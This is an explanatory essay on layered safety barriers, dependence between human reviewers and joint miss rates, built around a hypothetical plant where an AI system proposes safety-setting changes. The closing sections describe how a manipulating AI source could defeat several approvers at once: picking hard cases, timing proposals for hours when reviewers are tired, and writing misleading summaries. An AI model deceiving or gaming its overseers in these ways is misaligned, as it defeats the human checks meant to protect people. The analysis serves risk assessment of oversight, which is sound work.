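# How one manipulating AI system can defeat several human safety checks at once

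## How layered safety models count people as barriers

Plants, hospitals and airlines that run dangerous processes rarely rely on a single defence. They use several in a row, so that if one fails, another is still in place to protect people. Some of these defences are machines, such as a valve that opens when pressure climbs too high. Others are people, such as an operator who can refuse an instruction, an engineer who checks a calculation, or a board that has to sign off. A human barrier is a person or group whose decision can by itself stop a threat from becoming an accident or limit the harm. A reviewer is anyone who serves as a human barrier.

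Engineers often estimate the protection from such a row by multiplying the barriers' failure rates. If each of three reviewers misses one bad case in ten, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same bad case once in a thousand. Independence is doubtful when the reviewers all get their account of events from one AI system (the source), because an account that misleads one of them may well mislead the rest. The source may mislead them by mistake or by manipulation, which means influencing people's beliefs or choices in ways that bypass or impair their judgement, such as deception or pressure. Giving someone sound and relevant reasons is not manipulation, however persuasive the reasons are.

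Counting people as safety layers is a much older practice than AI systems that can manipulate people. It comes from two diagrams and a method of calculation, which differ widely in how much they assume about whether the layers fail together.

### Slices and holes

The better known diagram is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied everyday slips before he studied accidents. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces its first version to a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a series of overlapping planes, and Reason added holes to them. The planes came from the nuclear industry's idea of "defence in depth", placing several protections one behind another. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, suggested comparing the planes to slices of Swiss cheese a few years later.

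*Human error* (Reason, 2000) gave the model its familiar form. Each defensive layer is a slice. Some layers are engineered (alarms, automatic shutdowns), some rely on people (surgeons, pilots, control room operators), and some consist of procedures. Every slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but harm occurs when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

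Reason sorted the holes by origin. Active failures are the errors and rule violations of people at the front line, such as pilots or nurses. Latent conditions are weaknesses created by decisions made elsewhere, such as inadequate training or postponed maintenance, and they can lie dormant for years. He first called them latent errors, but Larouzee and Le Coze report that Wreathall talked him out of the name because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. Latent conditions can also cause harm without any front-line error. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the example of the two space shuttle losses, in which management decisions before launch contributed to both accidents but the crews' actions did not.

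People appear in the model both as slices and as makers of holes, and professionals have sometimes disagreed about when a person is a slice. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, asked 85 people in health care quality and safety who said they knew the model well whether a slice could stand for a health care professional. Perneger had marked "yes" as wrong, but reclassified the item as ambiguous after other experts advised him that a professional could count as a barrier if the job was primarily to prevent errors or harm. On that reading, a board that exists to approve or refuse changes is a slice, but a technician who happens to be in the room is not.

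### The bow-tie, with a plant to draw on it

The bow-tie diagram has more structure. The earliest known mention is in course notes that the British company ICI prepared for a lecture in Queensland, and Shell was the first major company to adopt the method throughout its business. The fullest guidance comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an arm of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and the Energy Institute (EI) in London. Their *Bow Ties in Risk Management* sets out eight elements, which are easiest to follow in an example.

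In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI system proposes changes to safety settings, such as the pressure at which an alarm sounds or the temperature at which a reactor shuts itself down. An operator, a process engineer and an approval board each review every proposal before it takes effect, and any one of them can refuse it. If a bad change still goes through, an alarm responder can limit the harm by acting when readings go wrong, and an incident lead can do so by directing the emergency response. Each of the five misses 1 case in 10, meaning they approve or fail to notice something that should have been stopped.

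| Element | What it is | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The dangerous thing or activity | A heat-producing reaction under pressure |
| Threat | Something that could lead to loss of control | A harmful change to a safety setting |
| Prevention barriers | What stops the threat short of the top event | Operator, process engineer, approval board |
| Top event | The loss of control at the centre of the diagram | The reaction runs out of control |
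| Mitigation barriers | What limits the harm afterwards | Alarm responder, incident lead |
| Consequences | The harm that can follow | Fire, explosion, toxic release |
| Degradation factor | A condition that weakens or defeats a barrier | An operator at the end of a double shift |
| Degradation control | A measure that keeps such a condition from weakening the barrier | A cap on working hours |

A bowtie diagram shows threats on the left, the top event in the center, and consequences on the right. The worst outcome occurs only if every barrier along the path fails or weakens. Degradation factors, which older texts call escalation factors, are attached to individual barriers. CCPS and EI equate them with the holes in the slices of Reason's Swiss cheese model.

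The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), the professional body for the field in Britain, classes human error as a degradation factor, meaning something that can defeat a barrier. *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* (McLeod and Randle, 2017) gives the example of a crane. The threat is a lift beyond the crane's capacity, and one barrier against it is the planning and lifting procedure. Many companies would draw "driver error" as a separate threat and add many measures against it. CIEHF draws it as one of several things that can defeat the procedure, which keeps attention on whether the procedure works.

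McLeod and Randle argue that the bow-tie method presupposes no theory of accidents. It requires only that some controls can block the path from threat to top event, whatever happens along that path. They are responding to a common complaint about the diagram's left-to-right layout. Many readers take the layout to mean that accidents run in a line from cause to effect, and Nancy Leveson, Erik Hollnagel and other safety theorists have long argued that accidents in complex organisations don't. An analyst could start with Leveson's method, STAMP, which treats accidents as failures of control, or with Hollnagel's FRAM, which looks for ways that ordinary variations in work reinforce one another. The analyst could then use a bow-tie to list the controls able to catch the problems found.

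The reply seems right about linearity, and McLeod and Randle concede that many users do think linearly. But linearity is a separate issue from whether two barriers on the same path can fail for the same reason. Someone could reject every linear theory of accidents and still draw the operator, the engineer and the board as three unconnected boxes.

### What a person must do to count

One drilling contractor's bow-tie for well control listed 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (Johnson, Manton and colleagues, 2018), a paper that introduces the CCPS and EI book, reproduces it as a warning, because a long list of supposed barriers can persuade managers that an accident cannot happen. The book requires a barrier to be "effective, independent and auditable". An effective barrier can stop the threat completely without help. An independent barrier does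 not depend on the threat or on the other barriers along the same path. An auditable barrier is one that someone can check still works. Under this rule, there are typically between one and five barriers for each threat.

An active barrier also needs something to detect the problem, something to decide what to do, and something to act. An emergency shutdown valve does only the last of these, so it can't work as a barrier without a pressure sensor and a logic controller.

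CIEHF's criteria are close to these. Every control must have an owner, be auditable and be traceable to a requirement in the organisation's management system. To count as a barrier, a control must also be effective, specific to the threat and independent of other protections against that threat. If a control does not qualify as a barrier, CIEHF calls it a safeguard, and CCPS and EI call it a degradation control.

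Much of what people do for safety falls into that lower category. Training, competence, audits and inspection programmes all matter, but none can stop a runaway reaction. Johnson and colleagues give the example of competence, which helps an operator control the reactor properly but prevents nothing on its own. Neglect can also move a barrier into the lower category. McLeod and Randle write that if a company won't pay to keep a barrier in working order and to prove that it works, it must stop calling it a barrier.

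Human performance that qualifies as a barrier tends to be rather mechanical. In CIEHF's specimen standard for the crane, the driver must recognise the overload alarm within one second and be able to stop the crane within three. The driver is not supposed to need any judgement to decide whether to stop. The plant's approvers, however, contribute only judgement, and nobody can write a three-second standard for deciding whether a new alarm limit is sound. McLeod and Randle also complain that bow-ties that rely on people rarely, if ever, specify how well those people must perform.

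The three approvers arguably still meet two of the criteria. Each is effective when they catch the problem, because each can refuse the change alone. The plant can make them auditable by recording their verdicts and checking them later. Independence is harder to achieve. Johnson and colleagues allow a process control system and its alarm to count as two barriers only if, among other things, they have separate instrument loops. A reviewer's equivalent of an instrument is their source of information about what the change would do. If the operator, the engineer and the board all get that information from the AI system's summary, their three decisions depend on a single instrument.

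### One credit per person

A bow-tie contains no numbers. Those usually come from layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which several chemical companies developed separately in the 1990s and which CCPS turned into a textbook in 2001. The analyst takes one scenario, estimates how often it starts, and multiplies by the probability that each protection layer fails when called on:

accident frequency = starting frequency × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

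The analyst then compares the result with a target. Suppose the AI system at the plant proposes ten harmful changes a year. If each of three approvers fails to stop 1 in 10, the formula gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year, or one harmful change getting through per century. Including the alarm responder and the incident lead lowers the estimate to one uncontained accident every 10,000 years.

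In LOPA, 1 in 10 is a common starting value for a person's probability of failure, but it comes with conditions. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, accept this value on expert judgement alone only where the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, works from explicit criteria and instructions, does not need several people for a critical response, and can see whether the action is working. Otherwise the site has to support the number with a calculation or data from drills. They wrote these conditions for people answering alarms, and the plant's alarm responder might meet them. An approval board would have trouble meeting them because it consists of several people weighing a proposal that no instruction covers. For the board, 1 in 10 is therefore an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

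LOPA also restricts how often a person may appear in the formula. Teaching slides from Purdue University put the rule bluntly: "Don't take credit for the operator more than once". The reason is that whatever caused the first mistake is probably still there. An operator who misread a gauge because of fatigue, illness, overload or a faulty instruction will bring the same condition to the next task, and a second factor of 0.1 would pretend otherwise. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, extend the ban to colleagues. An analyst may not use any one work group, such as an operations shift, more than once in a scenario. (Bridges and Dowell helped to originate LOPA and now sell consultancy in it, so they have an interest in people using it, though the rule itself makes LOPA harder to use.)

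The plant passes the work-group rule because the operator, engineer and board belong to different groups. An analyst who checked only this would accept all three factors of 0.1. But the rule is a shortcut. Bridges and colleagues give the broader test in their paper on human response: no single failure may disable two or more layers. A misleading account from a source that the operator, engineer and board all rely on is such a failure.

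British regulators have applied much the same reasoning to ordinary instruments. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, describes how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judges companies' claims about operators. Chambers worked at HSE's laboratory and helped to assess the LOPA studies that British fuel depots submitted after the Buncefield explosion of 2005. If an operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and display to notice a problem, HSE does not credit the operator as an independent layer. This applies even when the operator is alert, well trained and willing to act, because the operator's information still comes from the control system. An AI system that explains proposed changes is a far more elaborate display, but the person checking those changes depends on it in the same way.

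A strict analyst might therefore allow the three approvers one credit among them. The formula then gives 10 × 0.1, or one harmful change getting through per year instead of one per century. That may be too harsh, since the engineer could know things that the AI system left out, but LOPA doesn't allow partial credits. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA cannot be used at all where layers aren't independent, and that the analyst should instead use fault trees or event trees, more detailed methods that can represent a shared cause.

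### Who assumed that the holes were independent?

Leveson has charged the Swiss cheese model with making this mistake. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she writes that the model assumes that barriers are independent and that whether their holes line up is partly random. She also calls it a reworking of the 1930s domino model, in which each falling piece knocks over the next. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still classes both as chain-of-event models. Her two criticisms fit together oddly, because dominoes in a row are highly dependent on one another.

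Hopkins, writing in Reason's defence, rejects the comparison with dominoes. He says that if barriers were independent and each seldom failed, they would be extremely unlikely to all fail together. In a footnote, he adds that real barriers often aren't fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he doesn't consider this a flaw in the model. He argues that major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and that this can often be traced to a small number of organisational causes.

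Reason's own writing better supports Hopkins's view. In Reason's 2000 account, the holes in the layers open, shut and shift, and he attaches no probabilities to them. Latent conditions can also make layers fail together. For example, a cut to the training budget weakens every layer that relies on trained people. Reason and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that no crucial experiment could refute the model and that he had never meant it as a scientific model of that sort. If so, it can't be used to calculate the joint probability that the layers fail.

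Still, a reader can infer from Reason's picture that the barriers are independent, even though Reason did not build that assumption into it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of this in its glossary entry *Swiss Cheese Model*, using the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. A hospital might have three checks to prevent this: labels on the X-rays, a mark that the surgeon makes on meeting the patient, and a last look at the records in the operating room. In an emergency, all three can fail at once. A hurried technician hangs the film backwards, the patient is unconscious, and the surgeon first sees the patient on the operating table. AHRQ calls this a common failure mode and says that in health care the slices line up distressingly often compared with what independence would predict. CCPS and EI give an industrial example, in which underfunding or late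 maintenance weakens many barriers at the same time.

Users of the model often forget latent conditions, which are the main connection between its slices. Perneger's own summary has the holes opening and closing at random and lining up by chance, which goes beyond Reason's sentence about them. Of Perneger's 85 respondents, 76 agreed that plugging a hole makes the system safer, but only 28 recognised that a hole could be a latent error. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities looks harmless to someone who has forgotten latent conditions, but it applies LOPA's formula to Reason's picture without LOPA's rule that the layers must be independent.

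Perneger also remarks that the model directs attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". That suits a hospital where tired people make mistakes. It suits the chemical plant less well if the AI system is manipulating its reviewers. One refusal is enough to stop a change, so misleading the operator achieves nothing unless the engineer and the board miss the same case, and the system therefore has to open holes that line up.

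## How dependence between reviewers changes the chance that all of them fail

Multiplying the miss rates of the plant's three approvers gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three miss the same case. The probability that every reviewer in a set misses the same case is called the joint miss rate. The multiplication is correct only if the engineer is no more likely to miss a change when the operator has missed it. Dependence is the degree to which one reviewer's miss raises the probability that the next reviewer misses too.

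In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate the chance that ten protections all fail, at the two extremes of dependence, when each fails 1 time in 10. Their protections are technical methods for making AI systems safe, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. If the ten are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, each fails exactly when the others do, so they all fail together 1 time in 10 and nine of them add no protection.

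The chance that all three of the plant's approvers fail ranges from 0.001, which matches the LOPA result with three credits, to 0.1, which matches the result with one.

### Five points on a scale

Since about 1980, nuclear engineers have had a method for cases between these extremes, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It comes from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980), which Swain and Guttmann, two Sandia analysts, prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst considers how closely two successive tasks are related in function, place and time, and picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has an equation for the probability that the second task fails, given that the first one did.

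Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the five equations are one equation with different settings:

P = a + (1 − a)k

The basic error probability, k, is the chance that the second reviewer would miss the case if the first reviewer's miss made no difference, and a is the degree of dependence. One way to read the formula is that the second reviewer repeats the first one's miss with probability a, and otherwise judges the case independently and misses it with probability k. For three reviewers who each have k = 0.1, the chance that all three miss the case is 0.1 × P × P.

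| Level of dependence | THERP equation | a | P when k = 0.1 | All three miss | At the plant, one harmful change gets through every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 100 years |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0021 | 48 years |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 1/7 | 0.23 | 0.0052 | 19 years |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.030 | 3.3 years |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 year |

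Even "low" dependence doubles the joint miss rate. Dependence also makes improving individual reviewers less effective, because better training lowers k but doesn't change a. If the plant halves every reviewer's basic miss rate to 0.05, the joint miss rate falls by a factor of eight under independence. Under high dependence it falls from 0.030 to 0.014, a factor of just over two.

The numbers 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 have no documented technical basis. Yang and Park point out that the handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. They have begun to estimate a from simulator trials. Moving from "low" to "high" dependence multiplies the plant's joint miss rate by 14, so an analyst's choice of level can determine whether a design looks acceptable.

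THERP's scale also starts at zero dependence, so it has no level for cases where an error makes a later success more likely. For example, an engineer who knows that the operator has been careless lately might check more closely. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) compares THERP's scale with the full range of probabilistic dependence, which includes these cases.

The NRC has since developed a method that requires the analyst to give reasons. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021) describes its three steps. The analyst first checks whether two human failures are related through functions or systems, location, personnel, closeness in time, or procedures. If they are related but not completely dependent, the analyst does a quick screening calculation, a detailed one, or both.

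IDHEAS-DEP distinguishes three types of dependence. In consequential dependence, the first failure changes the conditions in which the second person works, for instance by leaving less time. Cognitive dependence concerns what people know and think, including the procedures and mental models they use to understand the situation. Resource-sharing dependence occurs when two tasks draw on the same limited staff, tools, water or electricity.

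In the screening step, the analyst gives each factor that applies its own probability and combines these with the basic error probability, k, as a "probabilistic sum", the chance that at least one of several independent things happens. If k is 0.1 and two factors apply, with made-up values of 0.05 and 0.1, the second person's chance of failure is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.23. With a single factor of size d, the sum is d + (1 − d)k, which is THERP's formula with d in place of a. The algebra is therefore similar, but giving each factor a separate probability is useful because it shows which condition to fix.

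IDHEAS-DEP fits the plant imperfectly. "Cognitive dependence" fairly describes three people who have read the same AI-written summary. But under this method the analyst mainly works out how the first failure affects the second, and at the plant there may be no such effect. The operator and the engineer could sit in different buildings, never speak, and still both approve a harmful change because the same summary misled them. The summary is a common cause, a single condition that raises the chance of failure in several barriers.

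### A floor under the product

Multiplying the reviewers' miss rates can also give a probability too small to believe. A company could add reviewers until the calculated chance that they all miss the same problem fell to one in a billion. Long before that point, they would be more likely to all fail because of something the calculation left out than through independent mistakes.

Nuclear analysts often deal with this by setting a minimum joint error probability, the lowest estimate they will accept for the chance that a whole string of human errors occurs. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces the practice to NRC guidance that suggested a limit of about 1 in 100,000 unless the analyst could justify a lower one. The NRC reasoned that an analyst can rarely rule out some random event, such as a heart attack, that upsets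 the whole response. Later documents sometimes relaxed the limit to 1 in a million. According to the paper, neither number has a particular technical basis, but both are convenient because they match common decision thresholds.

Presley and colleagues also object to applying the floor everywhere. Suppose two sequences of errors each have a calculated probability below 1 in 100,000, and the analyst raises both to that value. If the floor represents a single cause that would lead to failure in both sequences, such as one crew member's heart attack, adding the two probabilities counts the heart attack twice. The floor also makes a scenario with four or five chances of recovery look no safer than one with two or three, and it doesn't show operators what to improve. Presley and colleagues recommend calculating the best estimate without a floor, then repeating the calculation with one as a sensitivity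 test. If the decision would change, the analyst examines the scenarios responsible in detail.

The NRC's suggested floor of 1 in 100,000 would not help with the plant's figures. The three approvers' claimed joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times higher than the floor. The claimed rate for all five barriers, including the alarm responder and the incident lead, is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000, which just passes. The floor rules out only extremely low claimed rates, so the plant's claim could be wrong by a factor of 26 and still pass.

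The nuclear literature's account of causes may be more useful here than its limits. Presley and colleagues think it would almost certainly take a significant latent condition, such as serious errors in the crew's indications or procedures, for a crew to hold on to a wrong picture of the plant throughout an accident. The standard calculations assume that the instruments the crew needs are available and reliable, unless the analyst explicitly models a serious fault in them. For the plant's approvers, the AI system's account takes the place of those instruments.

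### One case in twenty

The factor of 26 comes from a calculation with invented numbers. Suppose that in 5% of cases, something raises every reviewer's chance of a miss to 0.8, such as a summary that leaves out the one test the change failed. In the other 95% of cases, each reviewer misses with probability 0.063. Apart from the shared condition, nothing connects the reviewers, who don't confer or know what the others decided.

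Each reviewer's overall miss rate is

0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.063 ≈ 0.10

so an audit of any one reviewer would find the familiar 1 in 10. The joint miss rate for three reviewers is

0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.063³ ≈ 0.0256 + 0.0002 ≈ 0.026

which is about 26 times the independent figure. At the plant, one harmful change would get through roughly every four years.

About 99% of the joint misses come from the 5% of cases where the shared condition is present, so improving the reviewers' ordinary work barely lowers the joint miss rate. If training halved the miss rate in ordinary cases, each reviewer's overall miss rate would drop from 10% to 7%, but the joint miss rate would fall by only about 1% of its current value. Adding reviewers of the same kind helps a little more. Going from three to five would lower the joint miss rate from 2.6% to about 1.6%, whereas five independent reviewers would all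 miss only 1 case in 100,000.

The calculation also shows a weakness in THERP, which adjusts each reviewer's chance of failure only for the failure immediately before it. If the analyst knows only that the operator has missed a case, the chance that the engineer also misses it rises from 10% to 36%, because the case now looks more likely to be one of the bad ones. If the engineer misses it too, the board's chance of missing it rises to 72%. An analyst who correctly measured the 36% for the first two reviewers and reused it for the third would get a joint miss rate of 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.36, or 0.013, about half the true rate.

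### Reviewers who never meet can still fail together

The same thing happens without a misleading summary, as long as some cases are harder than others. Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write separate versions. The teams would not communicate, so the engineers expected the versions to fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who has also criticised Reason's model for assuming independence, tested this with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

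Eckhardt and Lee had published an explanation a year earlier, in 1985, that also applies directly to people. It centers on the difficulty function θ(x), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer misses case x. Suppose the plant draws two reviewers independently from the same pool and gives both case x. Each misses it with probability θ(x), and neither verdict affects the other, so both miss it with probability θ(x)².

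An analyst rarely knows in advance which case will arrive, so the figure that matters is the average over all cases. Writing E for that average, a single reviewer's miss rate is E[θ] and the joint miss rate for two is E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²

Rearranging gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

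The first term on the right is the joint miss rate given by the product rule. The second term, the variance, is what that rule leaves out. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard, which hardly ever happens. In the example with one bad case in twenty, the first term is 0.010 and the variance is 0.026, so two reviewers both miss 0.036 of cases. For three reviewers, the joint miss rate is E[θ³], which happens to be close to the variance in this example but is a different quantity.

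Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. Every program handles the most common input correctly, and that input occurs 99% of the time. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. Under the product rule, two independently chosen programs would both fail about 3 times in 100,000, but they actually both fail about 370 times. The average failure rate is low because nearly all the inputs are easy, but the failures are concentrated on the few inputs that most programs get wrong.

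Using multiple versions still seems worthwhile, although some people took results like these as a reason to give up on it. Knight and Leveson also tested groups of three versions that decided by majority. On average, these groups were about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some were worse than some individual programs. The second reviewer in the bad-case example is also worth having, since two reviewers miss 3.6% of cases and one misses 10%, but it would be wrong to claim the 1% miss rate that independence would give.

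Eckhardt and Lee also assume, optimistically, that for any given case, one reviewer's verdict carries no information about another's. Littlewood and colleagues note that even supporters of separate development might regard this as an ideal no project could reach. Reviewers who talk to each other, or who can see that a colleague has already approved a change, will usually fall short of that ideal.

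### When the hard cases differ

If the second reviewer comes from a different pool, with different training or different tools, there are two difficulty functions. Littlewood and Miller extended the result to this situation in 1989. Call the two pools A and B. For a given case, both reviewers miss it with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and averaging over cases gives

E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

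The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, which happens when A's hard cases tend to be easy for B. The two reviewers then both miss a case less often than the product rule predicts, a possibility for which THERP has no setting.

There is some evidence that this happens with people. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) analyses an experiment in which computer science students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. The experimenters planted eight faults in each program and trained some students to check the code by reading it and others to test it by running it. The final data covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

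| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of faults one checker misses | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Average share of faults one tester misses | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Checker and tester both miss, by the product rule | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Checker and tester both miss, by fault-by-fault calculation | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two checkers both miss | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers both miss | 28.2% | 32.9% |

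In Program 2, the covariance was negative. One fault there escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers. In Program 1, the covariance was slightly positive, and the joint miss rate was just above the product of the separate miss rates. In both programs, a mixed pair had a lower joint miss rate than two testers or two checkers. The last three rows combine miss rates for individual faults, assuming that people working on the same fault miss it independently; nobody observed actual pairs. With eight faults per program, the difference in sign between the programs could also reflect which faults the experimenters happened to choose. The advantage of a mixed pair over two people of the same kind looks more trustworthy than the claim that its joint miss rate can fall below what independence would predict.

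In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that using a different method has a drawback if that method is a poor one. For example, a second reviewer with unusual training doesn't help if they find nothing.

A reviewer can be much less accurate than the others and still be the better choice. Dung and Mai make this argument for technical methods, saying that developers should often prefer a less reliable one whose failures don't coincide with the rest. Suppose a company has the three reviewers who share one bad case in twenty, and replaces the third with someone who misses 30% of cases, three times the old rate, but whom the shared condition doesn't affect. The joint miss rate falls from 0.026 to 0.036 × 0.3, or 0.011, so a company that ranked candidates by individual accuracy would hire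 the wrong person. Anyone outside the shared condition who misses less than 72% of cases would improve on the original third reviewer.

Littlewood and Miller also proved that, other things being equal, spreading reviews as evenly as possible over the available methods is best. With five reviews and three methods, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1. This holds when it is enough for one reviewer to catch the problem. It can fail when two out of three reviewers must agree, and in some artificial examples mixing methods makes a majority vote worse.

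### Why counting "effective voters" doesn't work for a chain of vetoes

Much of the writing about groups of fallible judges concerns majority votes, and a convenient formula from that setting is easy to misapply. Suppose n people vote and the correlation between any two people's errors is γ. The share of wrong votes varies from case to case, and its variance is 1 + (n − 1)γ times what it would be for n independent voters. The group's average is therefore only as steady as that of a smaller independent group, whose size is the effective number of voters:

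n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

The effective number of voters is n when γ = 0 and one when γ = 1, and it can't exceed 1/γ however large the group is. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, γ is the same quantity as THERP's a. For the reviewers with one bad case in twenty, γ is about 0.29, so three of them count as 1.9 voters, and no number of them would count as more than about 3.5.

A majority vote fails when more than half the votes are wrong, so the variance of the share of wrong votes helps estimate how often it fails. A chain in which any reviewer can refuse fails only when every reviewer is wrong, and pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine how often that happens. Treating the three reviewers as 1.9 independent ones gives a joint miss rate of 0.1 to the power 1.9, or about 0.012, which is half the true rate. With thirty reviewers, the same formula gives a joint miss rate about ten times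 too high.

Adding reviewers also affects the two arrangements differently. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that independent voters who are each right more than half the time can reach any level of reliability if there are enough of them, but that their error rate has a floor if a shared cause of error can make each of them wrong more than half the time. Each reviewer gets 80% of the bad cases wrong, so a large committee voting by majority would approve nearly all of them, and its miss rate could not fall much below 5%. In a chain of vetoes, each added reviewer has a 20% chance of stopping a bad case that the others have let through, and ten reviewers would jointly miss about 0.5% of cases. However, each added reviewer could also veto a sound change.

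The plant has both arrangements. If the approval board decides by majority, the effective number of voters is a reasonable guide to how much the board's size improves its verdict. The board then counts as one reviewer in the chain, alongside the operator and the engineer, and the formula is no use for calculating the chance that they all fail.

### If the source chooses the cases

Every average so far depends on how often each kind of case turns up. Littlewood and colleagues call this the demand profile, and they stress that a reliability figure holds only for a particular profile. A program that performs well for one group of users may perform badly for another that uses it differently. The difficulty function depends on the reviewers and their working conditions, but the demand profile depends on whoever sends them cases, which at the plant is the AI system.

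Suppose an audit finds that each approver misses 10% of cases and that all three miss 2.6%. Both figures may be accurate for the audit's cases, of which 1 in 20 was a bad case. If the system later sends harmful changes of which 1 in 5 is a bad case, each approver's miss rate rises from 10% to 21%, and the joint miss rate rises from 2.6% to 10%. If every harmful change is a bad case, each approver misses 80% and all three miss 51%. The plant's ten harmful proposals a year would then lead to about five failures, although none of the approvers has become less careful or skilled.

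The reviewers are also statistically independent in that last situation. Every case is equally hard, so the variance of θ is zero and the product rule correctly gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. An inspector who checked only for dependence would find none and might be reassured.

Using different kinds of reviewer limits a manipulating source's choice of cases but doesn't remove it. In the signalling experiment's first program, a checker and a tester would both miss an average fault about 20% of the time, but they would both miss one particular fault about 41% of the time. A source that could always pick that fault would double the pair's joint miss rate. In the second program, where the covariance was negative, picking the worst fault for the pair would still raise the rate from 18% to 30%. These figures assume that the reviewers' difficulty functions stay fixed, but a source that can write each reviewer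 a personalised message might be able to change them.

To select cases like this, a source needs only a rough idea of which ones are hard. In Littlewood and colleagues' five-input example, the hardest input makes up less than half a percent of the total, and a randomly chosen program fails on it 70% of the time. Sending only that input would raise the chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail from 0.37% to 49%. Just avoiding the most common input, which every program handles correctly, would raise it to 37%.

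## What a manipulating source adds to ordinary common causes

Fatigue and badly written procedures are indifferent common causes, meaning that they weaken the barriers by the same amount whether or not a miss would let something dangerous through. A tired operator misses more harmful changes, but is no more tired when a harmful change is waiting for approval. A strategic common cause, such as a manipulating AI system, changes its behaviour depending on what gets past the reviewers. It can send them the cases they find hardest, choose the moment and the argument, and learn from refusals.

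Safety engineers mostly deal with causes that have no intent, while computer security specialists expect an opponent. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the people who oversee an AI system as targets themselves. It lists both fatigue and threats as things that can make an overseer lose self-control, but notes that under a threat another agent steers what the overseer does. The attackers it considers are mainly people, though it adds that a powerful AI agent subverted by an attacker could itself try to evade oversight.

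### Why an honest audit's figures don't carry over

Suppose the plant audits its three approvers with test cases, and the AI system describes every case honestly. Each approver misses 10% of the harmful changes, the misses look independent, and the joint miss rate is 1 in 1,000. These figures are averages over the cases, hours and descriptions that happened to occur in the audit. A manipulating AI system can instead choose the cases, hours and descriptions that make the approvers most likely to miss a harmful change.

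A source that chooses the cases, and so sets the demand profile, does best with changes that are fairly hard for everyone to catch. If the operator misses a change 90% of the time and the engineer misses it 5% of the time, the change gets past both about 4.5% of the time. If each of them misses it half the time, it gets past both 25% of the time, although the average miss rate is almost the same.

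Timing can do as much damage. Suppose each approver misses 5% of harmful changes when fresh and 30% when tired, and is tired a fifth of the time, which again gives 10% overall. If their tired spells fall at unrelated times, their misses really are independent and the audit is right. But all three are tired together about 0.8% of the time, or one hour in 125. A source that holds its proposal back for such an hour gets it through with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, which is 27 times the audited rate. The approvers' fatigue is no worse than before and no more correlated. (The source does need some way of telling when people are tired, but a shift roster might be enough.)

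An analyst could find both of these weaknesses in the old audit data by looking separately at the hard cases and the bad hours. The argument, however, changes the difficulty function itself. This function, θ(x, m), is the probability that a reviewer misses case x after reading account m. The audit contains only honest accounts, so it estimates θ only for those. More auditing of the same sort would make that estimate more precise, but would not show how often reviewers miss cases after reading misleading accounts.

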